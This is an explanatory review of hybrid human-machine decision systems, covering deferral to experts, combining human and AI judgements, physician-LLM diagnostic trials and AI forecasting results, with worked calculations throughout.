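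More experts can also make the machine worse. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the machine's own classifier then tends to underfit, failing to learn even the patterns in its training data. Mozannar and Sontag's loss helps illustrate the problem. If it gains one term per expert, and each expert is right 90 per cent of the time, the correct answer gets 53 per cent (1 / 1.9) of the training weight with one expert but only 11 per cent (1 / 9.1) with nine. Liu and colleagues attribute the underfitting to the difficulty of learning which expert to trust. Their remedy picks out one expert who appears reliable, making the problem much like the single-expert one.

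A system that limits only total spending can still overload its best expert by sending that expert every case. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) therefore proposes a method that gives each participant a separate long-run limit and learns their strengths while the system is running.

Experts' availability and accuracy can also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the pool of available experts can change with every case. The system gets feedback only on whether the answer it chose was right, not on what the other experts would have said. To keep learning, it occasionally picks at random from all the available options, which include the machine's possible answers as well as the experts. This would be hard to justify in a hospital, where a patient could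 be given a random diagnosis to improve the routing of later cases.

Learning under these conditions may also be slow. Dang and colleagues guarantee that the total extra loss over T cases, compared with the best fixed rule of the same kind, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The guaranteed extra loss per case then shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. By then the experts may have changed again. (Under a stronger condition on the machine's scores, four times as many are enough.)

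A person's accuracy can change within one shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall, the share of real positives they found, fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 consecutive readings. If a program's recall on the same images were 72 per cent, a rule based on recall alone would send cases to the radiologist at the start of the run and to the program by the end. A rule that used the radiologist's average recall would not make this switch.

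### Confident errors

Improving the confidence score may help more than improving the experts. In the 1,000-question service, even perfect experts would leave the machine's 40 confident errors uncorrected. If the experts' accuracy on hard questions rose from 85 to 95 per cent, the service would make 16 fewer errors. If the score put 80 of the machine's 100 errors among the deferred cases, instead of 60, it would make 20 fewer.

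Confident errors are also hard to discover. The service can check the machine's answer against an expert's when a case is deferred, but otherwise it finds out about an error only if somebody complains. Suppose the machine is right on 80 per cent of one kind of question, and experts check ten of its answers. There is an 11 per cent chance that all ten are correct (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If the system then stops deferring such questions, it no longer collects the expert answers that would reveal the machine's true error rate.

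Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues designed their method to avoid this problem. For each confidence level, it uses a cautious lower estimate of the machine's accuracy, which rises only as expert answers accumulate. With their settings for 100,000 questions, ten correct answers out of ten give a lower estimate of only 25 per cent, and forty out of forty give about 71 per cent. The method therefore keeps sending questions at that confidence level to experts until there is good evidence that it can stop.

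Saketos and colleagues tested it with small language models that answered each question 20 times, using the level of agreement as the confidence score. Agreement was a useful guide on mathematics questions but nearly useless on medical exam questions. Even when all the answers to a medical question agreed, one model was right only 79 per cent of the time and a smaller one 68 per cent. On these questions, a rule that used the agreement score without adjustment had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning method. However, the researchers assume that experts are always right, so an expert's mistake would be counted as correct in the estimates.

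A simpler precaution is to reserve some expert time for checking confident answers chosen at random. If experts check 20 of the 840 each day, they will find about one error a day. That barely changes the day's accuracy, but after 30 days, 600 checks give the service a fair estimate of how often its confident answers are wrong.

### A fast model, a slow model and a person

Deferral can also have several stages. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) combined a fast language model, a slower reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) and a human expert. The fast model, Llama 3.1 405B, estimates the chance that its answer is correct. It answers if the chance is high, sends the question straight to the person if the chance is very low, and otherwise passes it to the reasoning model.

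The reasoning model defers to a person when its reasoning is long, since long reasoning often means that it is having difficulty with the question. To defer 10 per cent of questions, the system sends the person those with the longest reasoning.

The test used 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Without the fast model in front, deferring 7.5 per cent of questions cut the Qwen3 reasoning model's error rate from about 3 per cent to under 1 per cent on the questions it kept. This result rests on small numbers, because Qwen3 made only 14 errors on the 500 questions, and deferring about 37 questions left fewer than five errors. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94 to 97 per cent, but this required deferring up to 20 per cent of questions. OpenAI's o3 did not improve, because the length of its reasoning poorly predicted its errors.

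Adding the fast model saved time and money but reduced accuracy. In the table, accuracy is the average over deferral rates from 0 to 20 per cent, counting only questions that a machine answered.

| Questions that skipped the reasoning model | R1 accuracy | R1 time | R1 cost | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 time | Qwen3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | – | – | 99% | – | – |
| 50% | 93% | −26% | −36% | 96% | −28% | −2% |
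| 60% | 91% | −37% | −46% | 93% | −38% | −12% |
| 75% | 85% | −55% | −64% | 86% | −56% | −30% |

A chain that tries a fast model first and sends half the questions on to R1 saves less time than expected from the models' average response times. The fast model averages 12 seconds and R1 averages 90, so the chain should average 12 + 45 = 57 seconds, a saving of 36 per cent. The measured saving was 26 per cent, because the fast model handles the easy questions and those that reach R1 are harder than average and take it longer. Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag.

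They also assume that the expert answers instantly and is always right. If 10 per cent of questions go to a person who takes 6 minutes on each, the average time rises by 36 seconds with or without the fast model, and the saving for R1 falls from 37 per cent to about 26 per cent. The accuracy results also depend on the expert being right. Qwen3 was right on nearly three quarters of the questions it deferred, so a person who got fewer of them right would add errors.

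### A day of hard cases

Zellinger and Thomson call the rise in experts' error rate on deferred questions "accuracy drag". They suggest choosing experts by their performance on the kind of question the machine gets wrong. They speculate that many of the best mathematicians would do better than a language model on problems that need imagination but worse on routine problems, because they would get bored. If so, an entrance test full of routine problems would screen out the people best suited to the deferred questions.

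Deferral also biases how experts judge the machine and how managers judge the experts. The machine in the 1,000-question service is wrong on 10 per cent of all questions but on 37.5 per cent of those that reach the experts (60 of 160). Experts who judge it by the questions they see will trust it too little. Managers can similarly underrate the experts. Suppose a new version of the machine takes over 50 of the 160 questions, all easy ones that the experts got right 98 per cent of the time. The experts had been right on 136 of the 160 and are now right on 87 of the remaining 110, so their measured accuracy falls from 85 to 79 per cent even though they are as good as before.

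Hard questions probably take longer as well. If they need 9 minutes instead of 6, the two experts can answer only 106 a day.

### Artificial experts

One response is to train machines on the cases that people have resolved. Jakubik, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Efficiency of Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, call these machines "artificial experts". A general model handles familiar cases, and a detector sends unfamiliar ones to a person. The person's answers are used to train a new model that specialises in that kind of case. Once the new model is right on more than 95 per cent of test cases, it joins the system with its own detector, which selects the cases it can handle. An unfamiliar case then goes to the person only if no artificial expert's detector selects it, or if more than one does.

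The researchers trained the general model on photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed in handwritten digits, house numbers and clothes. At first the person classified 73 per cent of the images, and the whole system got 75 per cent right. After 30 rounds of training, the results depended on how the system assigned images to artificial experts. With a gating model, a separate network trained to assign the images, accuracy rose to 92 per cent and the person's share fell to almost nothing. With one type of detector instead, accuracy was the same, but 39 per cent of the images still went to the person. With another, the person's share fell to 27 per cent, but accuracy was 74 per cent.

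The experiment used a simulated person who never made a mistake, so all the errors in the original system must have come from the 27 per cent of images that the general model kept. It got nearly all of those wrong. Much of the improvement came from better routing of images that the general model should not have kept.

Real experts make mistakes, and an artificial expert will learn them. The entry test will not detect these mistakes if the same experts supply the test answers. If experts are right on 85 per cent of hard cases and the artificial expert agrees with them on 95 per cent, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent.

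Jakubik and colleagues acknowledge that the gating model is also poor at detecting kinds of case it has never seen, and needs a person to label enough examples first. Yet it is the version that leaves the person with almost no cases, so an artificial expert may answer a new kind of case wrongly without anyone finding out. The same can happen if familiar cases gradually change, since a model that has replaced the person no longer receives the person's corrections. The few cases that still reach people will be the strangest, and people will have had less practice with similar cases.

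Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is compared with a human review. Jakubik and colleagues scored each system by its accuracy minus half the person's share of the work, which treats one error as equal to two human reviews. Artificial experts scored higher until an error counted as much as about ten reviews. Beyond that the conventional system was better, and a missed melanoma is far worse than ten reviews of a photograph.

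## Combining human and machine judgements

A system can have a person and a machine answer the same case separately and then merge their answers by a fixed rule, rather than deferring to one of them. Each can then offset some of the other's mistakes. This takes a person's time on every merged case, so it makes most sense when errors would have very serious consequences, or when many people will use the same judgement, such as an estimate of the probability of a war.

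### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a person and a machine each estimate how many patients a hospital will admit next week. Neither is biased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many weeks, and both have the same error variance σ² (the average squared error). Error correlation, ρ, is the degree to which two judges err in the same direction on the same cases. It is 1 if their errors always move together and 0 if one judge's error gives no clue to the other's. The average of the two estimates has the error (e_H + e_M) / 2, and the variance of that error is

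(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two judgements halves the error variance when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but reduces it by only a tenth when ρ = 0.8. If each judge has a typical error of 20 patients, the average has a typical error of about 14 in the first case and 19 in the second.

If the errors of n judges each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n, which cannot fall below ρσ². A hundred near-copies of one model with ρ = 0.8 therefore remove only about 20 per cent of the variance, while one machine and one person with ρ = 0.5 remove 25 per cent. Averaging does not reduce a bias the judges share, so if both overestimate by 10 patients, their average does too.

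### When one judge is better

If one judge is more accurate, that judge should get more weight. Let w be the person's weight and 1 − w the machine's, and let σ_H and σ_M be their error spreads (the square roots of their variances). The variance of the mixture is

V = w²σ_H² + (1 − w)²σ_M² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Hσ_M

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes V as small as possible:

w = (σ_M² − ρσ_Hσ_M) / (σ_H² + σ_M² − 2ρσ_Hσ_M)

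The bottom line is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive. The person's weight is therefore positive only if the top line is, which requires

ρ < σ_M / σ_H

The same condition applies with the letters swapped if the machine is the weaker judge. If the person's spread is twice the machine's, the threshold is 0.5. The table shows this case, with the machine's variance set to 1 and the person's to 4.

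| Error correlation | Best weight for the person | Variance with the best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| 0.4 | 6% | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.75 |

A much weaker judge can help a little, but a simple average is worse than the machine alone in every row. Above the threshold, the best weight for the human estimate is negative, for example −18 per cent at ρ = 0.7. The two judges then share an error that affects the person more strongly, so a human estimate above the machine's suggests that both are too high. Using a negative weight is risky, because a small mistake in estimating ρ could turn the correction into a new error.

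Both spreads and the correlation have to be estimated from past cases with known outcomes, and sometimes there are none. *Hybrid Collective Intelligence for Decision Support in Complex Open-Ended Domains* (Trianni, Nuzzolese and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to merge expert and machine advice on adapting to climate change, and notes that for some problems the correct answer becomes known only in the distant future or not at all.

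### Merging labels and confidence

Labels such as "bear" and "dog" can't be averaged, because there is nothing halfway between them. Bayesian combination instead treats each answer as evidence about the correct label and weights it by how accurate similar answers have been.

Suppose a machine gives a blurred photograph a 70 per cent chance of showing a bear and a 30 per cent chance of showing a dog. A person says "dog" with high confidence, and past high-confidence answers were right 95 per cent of the time. The odds of bear to dog are then 70 × 5 to 30 × 95, which makes "dog" 89 per cent likely. If the person had low confidence and such answers were right only 60 per cent of the time, the odds would be 70 × 40 to 30 × 60, which would make "bear" 61 per cent likely.

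This multiplication assumes that the two judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If both tend to mistake blurred dogs for bears, it counts the same evidence twice. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) address this by estimating the correlation between the judges along with the model's other parameters. In their model, the person and the machine each have a hidden score for every possible label. The two scores for a label are correlated, and the correct label gets higher scores on average. The machine outputs its scores as probabilities for all labels, but the person gives only one label and a confidence rating of low, medium or high. The researchers fit the model to images with known labels, then use it to calculate which label best explains both answers to a new image.

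One study tested a method of combining human and machine judgements on 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, each distorted at four levels of noise. The 145 participants provided almost 29,000 labels, and five image classifiers, retrained to varying degrees, labelled the same pictures. The correlation between the hidden scores behind these judgements was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. Because of the lower correlation between people and machines, a mixed pair was often more accurate than two people or two machines, sometimes even when the judge of the other kind was less accurate.

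Confidence mattered a good deal. At the highest noise level, mixed pairs were right on 74.8 per cent of images when the rule used both judges' confidence and corrected for their habitual errors on particular labels, and on 63.6 per cent when it used labels alone without that correction. Accuracy fell by 1 point when only the human ratings were left out and by almost 5 when only the machine's probabilities were, probably because the machine gave 16 numbers per image and the person gave one. Asking people how sure they are still improves accuracy and takes little effort. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the model to language models, taking the machine's confidence from perplexity, which is lower for options the language model rates as more probable.

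Mixing people and machines has limits here too. Steyvers and colleagues required a mixed pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is stricter than requiring it to beat its better member. Only pairs whose members had fairly similar accuracy passed. For example, adding the weakest classifier to one person did not always help as much as adding a second person. In their mathematics, as in the averaging formula, a higher correlation between person and machine lowers the pair's accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker judge's signal to the stronger's.

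### Physicians and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested merging human and machine judgements on medical diagnosis, an open-ended question with tens of thousands of possible answers. The study used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on cases with known answers. About 3,700 physicians, more than half still in training, had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses in order. Software then translated every answer into a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as one diagnosis.

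The merging rule gives each diagnosis d the score

S(d) = Σ w_j / r_j(d)

where r_j(d) is the rank that judge j gave it and w_j is the judge's weight. Suppose (with invented answers) that one physician ranks pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, another ranks pericarditis first and pulmonary embolism second, and a model ranks pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism second. If each physician has a weight of 1 and the model 1.5, pulmonary embolism scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. Pneumonia scores 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and comes second, although the judge with the most weight preferred it.

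The weights came from a fifth of the cases, and the researchers measured accuracy on the other four fifths, repeating the process with different divisions. Every judge started with a weight of 1. After each training case, a judge's weight rose by

s_j × (n − total score of all n judges) / n

If s_j is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a judge in a group of three gains 2/3 when only that judge is right and nothing when all three are right. The rule rewards judges for being right when others in the group are wrong. Many physicians had answered only a few cases, so all physicians had the same weight.

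One physician combined with one language model did better than either alone. Adding the best or second-best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician, and even a model that was worse than the average physician generally helped slightly. Adding one physician also improved all five models, including the four that were better than the average physician, though the best model gained least.

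Physicians and models could help each other because they often failed on different cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician had listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, usually in first place, and a group of five physicians had listed it 55 to 65 per cent of the time. The errors were still partly correlated, since physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51 per cent of all cases and so evidently found the cases the models missed harder than average. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to name the same first diagnosis than they were overall, while two models that were both wrong agreed with each other more often. Because there are so many possible diagnoses, wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so even two weak votes for the same disorder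 can be good evidence for it.

Some of this advantage may not carry over to a clinic. Editors had selected the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded routine and very obscure ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit. Physicians could submit a single diagnosis, while the models had to list five, which probably makes the physicians look worse on measures that count a correct answer anywhere in the list. No physician used the merged lists to treat patients.

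The models are also old. A physician's best weight under the weight formula falls as the machine improves, unless the physician's and the machine's errors also become less alike. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a more recent AI system with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of both views for the clinician. Average accuracy was 82 or 85 per cent, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first, against 75 per cent for clinicians with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, but its difference from the joint results was not statistically significant.

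### From hybrid tournaments to AI forecasters

Forecasting is a good test of combining human and machine judgements because the answers are probabilities and nobody can look up the outcome beforehand. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

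In the late 2010s IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition for systems that combined human and machine forecasts of geopolitical events. Zöller and colleagues cite research on such forecasts as evidence that combining human and machine judgements can help when the possible answers are few and well defined. Language models have since changed the machine's contribution, because they can read the news and explain a forecast in words.

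*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) summarises work by Schoenegger and colleagues showing that, by 2024, the median forecast of 12 language models had matched the accuracy of a tournament of about 900 people. But *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds that the average forecast of a group of models has about twice the Brier score, a measure of error, of a human prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. The two results are compatible because the 900 people each gave their forecasts once, without interacting, while traders keep responding to news and to each other, and have money at stake.

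The best individual forecasters kept their lead for longer. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on 99 questions. The bots' average score was 1.25 points below the professionals', with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had been 20 points behind. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The professionals' team outscored the bots' team on 64 per cent of questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins.

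On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places. Jeffrey Liang, who is based in Texas, built the winning bot alone and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

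The win is real but limited, because the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and the questions cover only about four months. The scoring also favours whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which suits a bot that can update its forecasts around the clock. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such placings to exhibition results.

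A similar caution applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing forecasting test. The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024. It compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time.

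### Whether human forecasts still improve the mixture

A machine that forecasts better than humans can still improve when its forecasts are combined with theirs, so the combination has to be tested separately. Most recent tests use a market price as the human forecast, and their results conflict. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the consensus on actively traded markets, but combining the two did better than the consensus alone. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the market alone had the best Brier score, at 0.176. The average of four models scored 0.219, a blend with 20 per cent weight on the models scored 0.179, and an equal blend scored 0.189.

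The weight formula explains this result. Brier scores are average squared errors, so they can replace the variances in the formula. The score of the equal blend implies an error correlation of about 0.92 between the models and the market. The threshold for the weaker judge is √(0.176 / 0.219) ≈ 0.90. The correlation is just above that, so the models, which are the weaker judge here, should get no weight. Correlations this high are not surprising in forecasts of single events. If two forecasters both give 30 per cent to something that then happens, they share an error of 0.7, even if they reasoned differently. Blending their forecasts can reduce only the part of the error that comes from their judgement.

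Sometimes the best combination gives human judgements no weight. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) merged prediction market prices for influenza with forecasts from the FluSight ensemble, a combination of disease models. The best weight for the market was zero on two of three scoring rules and 18 per cent on the third, where it barely improved the score. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) asked human experts and language models to predict how new ventures would turn out. Merging the best expert's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person and a model. Merging strong judges' predictions with those of weak ones generally made the results worse, which can happen simply because the weak ones get too much weight.

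Groups have done better than pairs in at least one study. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises experiments by Abels and Lenaerts with groups of 2 to 16 members, in which mixed groups beat both all-human and all-AI groups. The AI members were individually more accurate, while the human members were more varied.

Purely human and purely machine forecasts are also getting harder to find and test. Many traders on prediction markets now use AI, and ForecastBench gives the forecasting systems it tests the current market price on its market questions. Dominus (2026) calculates in a forum post, *The copier line*, that ForecastBench had tested 527 systems by August 2026, and that 442 of them scored worse than they would have by repeating the price they were given. None was reliably better than the price after a correction for the number of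 tests, though that correction is strict enough to hide small improvements.

A good market price often still improves a machine's forecast, but there is little evidence that one more person's opinion improves the best machine's. Professionals might improve it, since the two teams in the Metaculus tournament won on different questions, but Metaculus did not report a merged score. People may also have more to add on questions that tournaments rarely include. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there still expected top superforecasters to be ahead on such questions.

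Adding more machines does not substitute for adding a different kind of judge. In the Metaculus data, teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better than the top bot alone, but results worsened as the team grew towards all 173. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one who duplicates the rest.

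### Collecting answers before anyone sees the others

Merging answers works because each contains information that the others lack. Some of that information disappears if one judge sees another's answer first. Hemmatian and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could see each other's estimates converged on a narrower range, made larger errors as a group and became overconfident.

A person can become more accurate in this way while the mixture becomes less accurate. Suppose a person and a machine have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, so that the average of their estimates has a variance of 0.5. Now the person sees the machine's estimate and moves 60 per cent of the way towards it before answering. The variance of the person's answer falls from 1 to 0.52 (0.4² + 0.6²), which looks like a great improvement. But the average of the two answers now consists of 20 per cent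 human judgement and 80 per cent machine judgement, and its variance is 0.68 (0.2² + 0.8²). The error correlation has risen from 0 to 0.83. A rule could undo the damage if it knew how far the person had moved, but people move by different amounts on different cases. (When the person decides alone after seeing the machine's advice, nothing gets merged afterwards, and the problems are different.)

The remedy is to record each judge's answer and confidence before showing anyone the others' answers, which takes little effort. Metaculus, for example, hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots so the bots could not copy them. The judges can then discuss the question, as long as the system keeps their first answers. Hemmatian and colleagues report that groups whose members first explored alone and then gradually connected could beat groups with any fixed pattern of connections. According to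 the forecasting survey, discussion made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of identical ones, and giving each model different evidence reduced herding.

An expert and a machine can make correlated errors even when their answers are hidden from each other. Both may repeat a mistake from the same faulty report, and if people rely on the same models for years, their judgements may come to resemble the models' outputs. Recording the answers separately still lets the operator measure the correlation once outcomes are known and set the weights accordingly.

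## When a person makes the final decision on machine advice

In the most widely used form of hybrid system, according to Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, the machine makes a recommendation and a person decides. Few working systems merge human and machine answers with a formula. The person can overrule advice that looks wrong, but such advice is often right, so this arrangement is less safe than it seems.

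Let m be the machine's accuracy, a the share of its right advice that the person accepts, and c the share of its wrong advice that the person corrects. If each case has one right answer, rejecting right advice always produces an error, so

joint accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × c

With a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, and a person who accepts 90 per cent of right advice and corrects 40 per cent of wrong advice, this gives 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85. The machine alone would have scored 0.90. Over 1,000 questions, the person spoils 90 right answers and rescues 40 wrong ones. To break even they would have to rescue 90 of the 100 wrong answers, or 90 per cent. In general, the person has to correct at least this share:

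c ≥ m(1 − a) / (1 − m)

The table applies the formula to the same reviewer working with better and worse machines.

| Machine alone | Machine with reviewer | Wrong advice the reviewer must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 23% |
| 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 95% | 87.5% | Impossible |

A reviewer who rejects a tenth of a machine's right advice can still improve the results of a weak machine, but will worsen those of a strong one. Once the machine's accuracy passes about 91 per cent, the reviewer does more harm than good even if they correct every error. Correcting errors is also harder when a question has many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting wrong advice is enough, but on a question with fifty possible answers, the reviewer also has to find the right one.

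The same reviewer may still do better with the machine's advice than without it. If they would have answered 75 per cent of questions correctly unaided, advice from the machine, which is right 90 per cent of the time, has raised their accuracy by 10 points, to 85 per cent. A trial can therefore truthfully report that AI helped its users, even though the AI would have been more accurate alone.

### What the pooled experiments found

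In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) measured both effects by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores.

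The human-machine combinations did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the machine did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the scores are noisy, choosing the better partner after seeing both scores slightly overstates that partner's performance, so the true loss may be somewhat smaller.

Decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, showed a loss (g = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19). That gain was based on only 34 results and was not statistically different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person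 and the machine each made the whole decision.

Whether the person or the machine was better alone mattered more. The combination outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54). One research group ran the same design on different tasks, with a machine that was right 73 per cent of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with advice, still below the machine. On photographs of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with advice, better than either people or the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice about it.

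The average hides a great deal of variation, and most of these machines were simple classifiers.

### Radiologists with a chest X-ray program

Professionals can also fail to benefit from a machine that beats most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Each radiologist saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI program's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest specialists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

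The program was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them but did not become more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the program was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the program was uncertain. Clinical history, which the program was not given, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4 per cent closer to the specialists'.

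Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the radiologists had combined the two sources. They worked in log-odds, a scale on which a person can update a probability by adding the weight of new evidence. In the model that fitted best, a radiologist's estimate after seeing the advice was roughly

0.88 × their own log-odds + 0.26 × the weight of the program's evidence

Someone who correctly weighed evidence they did not already have would use 1 for both numbers. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20 per cent, and the program supplies new evidence that multiplies the odds of the condition by four. The estimate should rise to 50 per cent, but this formula raises it only to about 30 per cent.

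The radiologists also treated the program's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose one patient in ten has the condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and estimates a 50 per cent chance that this patient has it, while the program gives 30 per cent. Taken alone, the program's figure is evidence for the condition because it is well above one in ten, but if the program usually gives 60 per cent to images with such a shadow, 30 is a reason to lower the estimate. In 22.5 per cent of assessments, the program's prediction pointed one way on its own and the other way once the researchers allowed for what the radiologist had already seen. Advice made the radiologists less accurate in these cases.

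Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist who never sees its prediction. Radiologists took about 4 per cent longer when they saw the prediction. The program is an older image classifier, and the researchers leave open whether the conclusion applies to generative AI.

### Physicians with language models

In the first well-known trial of language model advice to physicians, those with access to the model scored only slightly higher than those without it, although the model could discuss a case and give reasons, which might have made its advice easier to use. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through up to six difficult cases in an hour, with or without GPT-4. Graders who did not know the assignments scored the physicians' diagnoses,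 the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92 per cent.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit ran from −4 to 8 points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that this range excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The review adds that the trial tested none of the proposed reasons for the gap, such as poor prompting or attachment to a first impression. GPT-4's own score comes from only three runs through the six cases.

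Later trials have mostly found a benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions, often with no single right answer, about what to do for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial in which the AI wrote a synthesis of both opinions, was a direct response to Goh and colleagues' result. Its designers instructed GPT-4 to collaborate, so the physicians did not have to work out how to prompt it.

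Newer models have raised the scores of both the clinicians who use them and the models alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 clinicians on complex kidney cases. They included the right diagnosis in their list of three 37 per cent of the time without help and 58 per cent after seeing GPT-5's suggestion. GPT-5 alone scored 77 per cent. The unaided group had no other reference tools, which probably increased the benefit.

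In Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues' *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for real cases that other physicians had referred to specialists. They scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but many AI systems scored higher still on their own. Physicians who used the model exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and often left out good recommendations it had made. Wu and colleagues calculate that plans including those recommendations would have outscored both the physicians and the AI. This estimate is optimistic because physicians at work have no panel of specialists to mark which recommendations are good.

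A smaller study had similar results. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians raised their adherence to clinical guidelines from 50.5 to 70 per cent after reviewing AI recommendations, and made very few harmful changes. More than half the cases fell outside their usual work, so the AI had plenty of room to improve their answers.

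*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to redo the opening calculation with real numbers. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer with citations from a system called CORA and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

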